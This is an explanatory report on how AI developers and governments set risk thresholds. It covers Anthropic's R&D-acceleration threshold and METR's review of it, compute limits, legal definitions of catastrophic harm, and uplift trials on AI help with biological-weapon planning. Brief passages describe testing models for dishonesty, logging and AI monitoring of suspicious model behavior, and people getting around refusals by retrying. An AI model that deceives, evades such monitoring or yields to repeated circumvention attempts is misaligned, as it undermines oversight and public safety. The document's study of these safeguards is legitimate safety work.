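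In its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic had also written privately that the overall factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

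METR also measured the acceleration more directly, using a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that after October 2025 Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026 was due to AI. The baseline for the comparison was March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's slow progress toward the end of that period may have made the later rise look steeper.

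AP (2026) reported the main finding as development running around twice as fast as a year earlier. This is almost exactly at the threshold, and the error range is far too wide to show which side Anthropic is on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, took the same evidence to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She published that view on November 6 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

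Four days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and there is a good argument for it. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterward.

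Under a simpler rule, like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed whenever it could not show that the factor was below 2. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have met that condition sooner, without any forecast.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a more serious reason for secrecy than chemical companies usually had, because helping competitors accelerate would add to the danger the threshold is meant to limit. But the public still has to take it on trust whether the threshold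 has been crossed.

#### What happens after the crossing

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and risk reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. It had already started some of the security projects in April. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

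None of this requires Anthropic to stop development. In its first policy, in 2023, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It publishes stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

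The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it changes what the threshold does. A worker's dose limit applies whether or not other employers obey it, whereas Anthropic's threshold now mostly determines what the company will investigate, record and publish.

### Why thresholds have moved

Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which makes it possible to trace its reasons:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
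|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only further tests | The original level was too low to need them |
| October 2024 | The company drops a required sixfold safety margin between tested models and a threshold | Nobody could predict the right margin |
| March 2025 | The threshold for AI research becomes two, one for entry-level work and one for dramatic acceleration | To clarify which safeguards each requires |
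| April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers could take it either way |
| May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts as acceleration, however much of it is due to AI | The threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing progress |

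Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR judged that the models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures can differ because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and may still fail.

The July change is more debatable. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and that AI doubles it again. Overall progress is then back at its old pace and the threshold is not met, although half of that progress now depends on AI. This is the right result if the aim is to detect a runaway acceleration, but not if the aim is to notice when people no longer control the research.

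The sixfold margin was effectively an uncertainty factor. In the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold margin and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, so it replaced the number with informal estimates. Anthropic justified this change more honestly than toxicologists first justified their factor of 100. But a crude margin lets outsiders see whether a company has kept to it.

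In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will modify the threshold or find another way around it. The record so far only partly supports him. Anthropic removed the replication threshold after deciding it was too low, and in July it narrowed the threshold for automated research. But four months later it declared the narrower threshold met, although the evidence would have allowed it to wait.

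### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many capability thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI system's help than without it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which compares a novice who uses the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up research, OpenAI compares researchers with their own performance in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns what a well-funded team could do without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and Anthropic suggests as a baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

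The choice can decide the result. In an invented example, a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task is 1 percent with the tools of 2021, 2 percent with the best AI of 2023, 6 percent with the models that competitors now sell, and 7 percent with a new model.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1 percent | 6 percentage points |
| Best AI of 2023 | 2 percent | 5 percentage points |
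| Competitors' current models | 6 percent | 1 percentage point |

A company that allows an increase of at most 3 points would have to add safeguards under the first two baselines but not under the third. Two companies with the same wording and test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The third row is the marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what other models already impose. It suits some decisions, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if each model is judged only on the risk it adds, the total can grow without limit. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 1 point, every release passes and the total risk rises by 10 points. The Concorde regulators also started from existing risk, but they fixed it as a number, so a series of worse aircraft could not raise it. A dated baseline,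 such as 2021 or 2023, has the same advantage, but the comparison gets harder to make every year because few volunteers still work as they did in 2021.

Companies differ in how far they reserve the right to use marginal risk. AI News reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Anthropic relies on competitors' models to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how they affected its reasoning. If the argument plays a major role, both its board and an independent trust must approve. Anthropic has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. That promise would let readers notice the ten-company problem but would not prevent the problem.

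### Numbers on named tests

Elon Musk's company xAI instead published maximum rates. Under its August 2025 risk management framework, it would release a model only if the model was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public test that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise appear to believe. The model also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

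Such rules are easy to check, at least for MASK, which anyone can run. Little evidence supports the numbers, however. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases passes, and xAI gives no reason to think that danger begins at 50 percent. The threshold is meant to limit the risk of losing control of a model, but nobody has established how the rate of lying on MASK relates to that risk.

The limit of 1 in 20 is stricter, but people who want a forbidden answer can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be

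1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, while a method that gets around the safeguards may work every time. A single rate can't distinguish these cases. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted questions passes, but with only 100 questions, its true rate could be as high as about 9 percent at 95 percent confidence. A limit modeled on the benchmark dose would apply to that upper bound instead of the observed rate.

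### Thresholds for computing power

Governments have mostly avoided judging what a model can do and counted the arithmetic needed to train it. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model that take part in each calculation, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

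Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

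Officials chose both main thresholds by looking at existing models. The Commission said in December 2023 that its threshold would cover the most advanced ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the European threshold was just below that figure and the American one about five times above it. Neither the EU nor the US derived its threshold from a level of harm. The tenfold difference reflects a choice about whether the duties should start with existing models or with the next generation.

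President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill with a 10²⁶ threshold in 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The European duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

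The reasons for counting operations are practical. A developer knows the approximate total before training begins, so duties can start before anyone has a dangerous model. Large training runs are expensive, so the rule spares universities and small companies. More computing power has also generally produced more capable models.

The main objection is that the same ability keeps getting cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, three years would bring four and a half halvings, or a factor of about 23. A model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would then need only

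10²⁶ ÷ 23 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

in late 2026, which is below even the European threshold. DeepSeek had already shown in January 2025 that this was a real possibility. With some further training, it turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, that came close to OpenAI's best released model at the time, on a training total of about a third of the European figure.

The count also misses computing power used after training, when a model reasons at length about a question or many copies work together. Raising the threshold would exempt more efficient models, and lowering it would burden many harmless ones. A compute threshold is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers must test their models, if officials revise it often. Neither the EU nor California uses one to decide whether a model is safe, and it would be a poor way to do so.

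### How much harm counts as catastrophic

SB 53 also defines the harm it is meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Other definitions differ widely:

| Source | Harm |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
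| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Governments have reported more than 7 million deaths from COVID-19, so the threshold at the bottom of the table is at least 140,000 times as severe as the one at the top. Anthropic acknowledges the difference. It uses "catastrophic" in its own, plainer sense, so it covers the legal definitions in separate documents.

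These figures set how bad a harm must be but not how likely. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people also includes a frequency, whereas California's law uses the word "material" instead of giving a probability. A developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it may decide for itself how much risk can remain. It can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because a precise promise is easier to break, companies have a reason to write vague thresholds, and the rule rewards them for supplying less information, as happens with small animal studies.

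The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, goes further on procedure. For each serious risk, developers who sign must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They may add estimates of the risk itself. They must justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for errors in testing and in the safeguards, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. In effect, they must complete all five steps from harm to limit, but each developer chooses its own limit because the code does not set a maximum probability of harm.

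### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, examined how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54:

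| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Reducing risks | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition, numerical or otherwise, that an outsider could check. Several companies measured their risk against competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

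SaferAI based the criteria behind these low totals on a scheme that its own staff helped to write, so a company that disagrees with the scheme will score badly however carefully it works. Stelling and colleagues also rated whether a commitment exists on paper, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on the choice of criteria than the totals do, because anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum.

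The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses companies' behavior more broadly, and none of the seven companies in its July 2025 AI Safety Index earned better than a C+. One of the expert graders observed that companies usually publish no explicit method linking a test to the risk it is supposed to measure. xAI's maximum rates have the same gap, which also affects companies that publish no numbers.

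### The case for thresholds without numbers

Developers say they use qualitative thresholds because the science is too young for anything else. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that a predefined test might miss a new danger or be triggered long before a model was dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to write into a policy. It later stopped listing required safeguards for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Since 2026, it has specified what a convincing argument for safety must show and has left developers to decide how to show it.

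Independent researchers share part of this view. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technological change. They also warn that some emerging AI safety practices conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. Experience in other fields is another reason not to rush to set a threshold. The factor of 100 and the one-in-a-million cancer risk became standards with little argument behind them and have been hard to replace, and the same might happen with a premature figure for AI.

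The argument is a convincing reason to avoid false precision, but a company can still be specific without numbers. It can set the baseline, state what kind of evidence would count and who decides, and commit to treating a threshold as crossed when the evidence is unclear. Most frameworks do only some of this. Numbers can also help before the science is mature, as the aviation target did even though regulators had assumed one of its inputs.

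Anthropic's factor of 2 has been useful in a similar way, although Anthropic has not explained why it chose 2 and nobody can yet measure the acceleration accurately enough to apply the threshold. Because the threshold was a number, METR could calculate 1.97, tell the public that "less than 2" was a misleading summary, and argue with Anthropic about a specific quantity before the company announced that it had met the threshold.

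## Trials that measure how much AI helps people do harm

Many AI thresholds depend on uplift, which researchers can measure in much the same way as they measure pain or liver damage. They give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. These trials are the closest thing AI safety has to a dose-response experiment, although most test only two doses, a model and no model.

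### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, so that differences in skill and patience roughly even out between the groups. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use a stand-in task, either a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills or a written plan that nobody carries out. Graders then score the work without knowing who had the model. Developers often supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to measure how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards.

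Uplift can be calculated as a ratio or a difference, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model raises novices' chance of success from 1 to 5 percent, and another raises trained biologists' chance from 20 to 56 percent. The first uplift is fivefold and the second is 2.8-fold. But if 100 people from each group tried, the first model would add 4 successes and the second would add 36. A limit on the ratio alone could therefore flag the first model and allow the second.

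### OpenAI's early trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to answer five written questions about different stages of making a biological threat. A specialist graded the answers blind from 1 to 10, and a second specialist checked the scores.

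GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the gain in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only the total score. The comparison between the groups is unfair to the students because they had the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

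OpenAI doubted that statistical significance was the right test. Significance tests mainly guard against reporting an effect that does not exist, but a developer looking for danger should worry more about missing a real one. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra information would be dangerous.

### Anthropic's pre-set levels of uplift

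Anthropic did set levels of uplift in advance. It published them in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, volunteers had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A few months later Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 8 to 10 people in each group:

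| Model and volunteers | Average score without it | Average score with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside volunteers | 24 ± 9 percent | 50 ± 21 percent | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27 ± 9 percent | 57 ± 20 percent | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside volunteers | 25 ± 13 percent | 42 ± 11 percent | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside volunteers | 25 ± 13 percent | 63 ± 13 percent | 2.53 |

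According to Anthropic, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons.

Anthropic's rules at the time required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. It therefore released Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which include automatic filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them and tighter security against theft. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).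 Sonnet 4 did not get the stricter protections. Both decisions were based on the trial and on other evidence, since outside experts had also judged Opus 4 more worrying and automated tests had given the same result.

Anthropic was right not to treat Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 as a pass. Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations of individual scores and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, it is roughly 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include 2.8. For Sonnet 4, the intervals are roughly 1.2 to 2.5 and 0.5 to 5.3, so its result supports the weaker safeguards only if the ± figures are standard deviations.

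Grading adds further uncertainty. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift fell from 2.1 to 1.53. That drop is twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 level.

The ratio also compares the marks plans received, rather than how many plans would have worked. In the Claude 4 trial, every volunteer made at least one critical mistake, so nobody in either group produced a workable plan. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even perfect plans from the group with AI would have given a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the fivefold level. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, the trial could not have reached it either. It may instead mean an average score of 80 percent, which the company had registered in advance as a sign of danger in the earlier trial.

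### Where 2.8 and 5 came from

Anthropic attributes both levels to "further threat analysis" of what a realistic trial might find. To be cautious, it then applied them to written plans, which it considers a much weaker stand-in for reality. It does not publish the analysis or say how much added risk it considered acceptable. It says only that its best estimates of how trial results translate into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. Because 2.8 is not a round number, it presumably came from a calculation, but nobody outside the company can check the inputs.

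Forecasters have supplied one public link between uplift and harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected that if a future laboratory trial of novices found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is roughly what would follow if a quarter of the risk came from people whose chance of success AI multiplies by five:

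0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

On the same assumption, an uplift of 2.8 would raise the risk by 45 percent. The forecasters did not make this calculation, and Anthropic may have assumed something quite different. But anyone who calls an uplift of 2.8 acceptable has to accept some increase in risk, and Anthropic has not published its figure for that increase.

By February 2026 Anthropic listed 2.8 simply as the threshold. It still relied on the result for Opus 4, although its most capable model by then was Opus 4.6. It now gives the stricter protections to every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, and reserves this expensive trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible use of money, because a trial of a stronger model could hardly change the decision. It also means the company no longer measures how much its best models help novices plan.

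Few developers had run such trials. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed trials for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, despite the 2024 study.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were answering biology questions better than many specialists. In a METR (2026) post, an organizer of a later trial reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

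The research organization Active Site tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The others could use only the internet, and firewalls blocked every known AI tool.

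The volunteers worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing human cells and producing a harmless virus. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions, and left irrelevant materials in the inventory so that people had to work out what they needed. Staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

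Nine people completed the three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with models and 5 of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

Other results suggested that the models helped more. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The gap was slightly wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. A Bayesian analysis that combined all five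 tasks put the uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people had finished, the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

Opus 4 was among the models used in the laboratory, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision. Both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62, just below 2.8. Taken literally, the practical trial supports the conclusion that Opus 4 gave novices an acceptable amount of help, which the planning trial could not support.

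That reading relies too heavily on nine successes. The upper end is so low partly because the control group happened to do slightly better. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the procedure into separate, partly simplified tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial still suggests that Anthropic was cautious, as it intended, when it judged written plans against a level meant for realistic trials.

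AI models help novices much more on computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based tests related to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87 that starts almost exactly at the top of the laboratory interval. Novices with models sometimes beat experts too.

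Several observations from the laboratory help explain the difference. People who used the models ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials in the hardest planning step. A beginner is unlikely to spot such a mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Four in ten people with access to the models never uploaded an image to them.

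Among people who had the models, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. By the last week, people with models considered them less useful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

### How many volunteers a trial needs

Active Site planned for about 75 people per group because it expected 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the group given AI to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters expected 12 and 27 percent. Only 6.6 percent of the control group completed them. Hong and colleagues calculated that, from this baseline, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise to roughly 12 percent.

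The standard formula shows how many people a trial of this kind would need. For a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, with an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 sets the 80 percent chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. Smaller effects need far larger groups:

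| Success with the model, if 5 percent succeed without it | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 5 | About 46 |
| 14 percent | 2.8 | About 160 |
| 10 percent | 2 | About 430 |
| 7.1 percent | 1.42 | About 2,000 |

A trial of Active Site's size is therefore big enough to detect a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one. Running the same eight-week program with 430 people per group would take volunteers about 134,000 hours.

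Showing that uplift is below a limit also takes a large trial. If a model gives no help and 5 percent of each group succeeds, a trial needs about 280 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of putting the upper end of the interval below 2.8. A developer that must meet this standard has a reason to run a large trial, whereas one that only has to report "no significant uplift" has an incentive to keep it small, as chemical companies did under the NOAEL.

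Researchers can get more information from a small group by scoring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. But partial progress doesn't itself cause harm, and someone has to decide how much each completed step should count.

Safety is another reason to keep trials small. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly because every repetition teaches more people about biological threats. It also screened the volunteers for criminal records and based each question on a different organism, so that the answers could not be combined into a single recipe.

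### Trials with trained scientists

Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, concerns teams that already have some expertise, so the company recruits people with doctorates. In its April 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave biologists without weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail.

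The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. In an earlier trial, 10 biologists using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so the newer Opus model appeared to help less than its predecessor. This may be due to chance or to the schedule, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either way, a difference of one mistake between two groups of 10 is weak evidence about the models.

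Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 mistakes, a tenth of the total, would be notable. It gives no reason for choosing a tenth. If the mistakes were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would leave

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15 percent

of protocols free of all 18. At the rate observed with Mythos Preview, the figure would be under 1 percent. The benchmark therefore corresponds to roughly one workable protocol in seven, at least on paper, which is a more meaningful quantity than an average number of mistakes. In reality some people are better than others, and a developer should care about the best protocol as well as the average one. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two mistakes.

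In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have counted even one plan as notable if graders found it both credible and heavily dependent on the model's help. This threshold is cautious because one capable person is enough to do harm. No plan met it, but the card describes no control group for this trial, so graders had to judge how much the model had contributed.

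The trials for Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, were no larger. In one, five teams each had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user, and no team produced a plan without critical gaps. In another, seven chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the chemistry trial showed a significant uplift but does not say how large it was.

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a beneficial task. Six pairs, each a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outscored all the pairs that had one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

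Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to the model canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no pair worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage was on this task. If all six pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic judged the risk of novel weapons from Mythos 5 to be low but very uncertain, and higher than for any earlier model.

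All of these expert trials tested plans and protocols on paper. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, because many of the most serious threats involve people who are already skilled, and trials with them will be much harder to run.

### Volunteers, attackers and newer models

Trials could overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and GovAI acknowledges that nobody yet knows which. An attacker may have years, whereas Active Site's participants had eight weeks and were not allowed to work at night or ask friends for help. But Active Site also gave them a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

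Some of this uncertainty will remain however many people take part. Anthropic says it cannot easily translate results into danger because it does not know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the real task. A larger trial would narrow the interval around the uplift for the substitute, but it would not show whether the uplift is the same for a weapon, much as better measurements of a mouse's immune cells cannot show that people will get ill.

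Volunteers are also contributing less to the results. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol alone, with extra tools, its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, slightly fewer than biologists made when using it. On Zhang and colleagues' tests, too, novices with models did worse than the models alone. If people add little or make the result worse, a trial measures how well they use a model as much as what the model can do, and the results could change as soon as people learn to leave more of the work to the model.

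In cyber security, a model can attack a test system directly, so developers have less need for volunteers. A trial of human hackers using AI could not test OpenAI's Critical threshold, which applies to models that work alone, but it would help assess AI Lab Watch's concern about such hackers.

The most practical problem is that these trials are slow. Active Site's volunteers started in June 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after Anthropic had replaced Opus 4 as its best model. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended. GovAI concludes that long trials cannot fit commercial release schedules and recommends running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. It sees a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as a bigger obstacle than cost.

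It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Anthropic did so with Opus 4, adding the stricter protections in May 2025, a month before Active Site's volunteers began work.

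## Estimating risk from AI test scores, expert judgement and incidents

Trials with volunteers take months, so developers judge most new models by automated tests. But the scores do not measure the probability of harm. For example, knowing that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking puzzles is not enough to predict how many companies criminals will break into with its help, or how much damage they will do. To estimate risk from test scores, analysts model how an attack unfolds, ask experts and forecasters for probabilities, and study past incidents.

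### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored developers' safety frameworks, made an early attempt to estimate a probability from a test score in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems with a targeted email and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at this step.

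The test was Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five puzzles with times between 7 and 330 minutes. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest their AI model could reliably solve. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and then answered again, all within 15 minutes per puzzle.

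The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time, which could reliably solve most puzzles of up to about 32 minutes. With a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they put it at 40 to 65 percent. The experts disagreed widely. The team had invited twenty, but only seven answered every question. It excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what it was asking. A group this small, working this quickly, cannot establish whether the true figure is nearer 40 or 65 percent.

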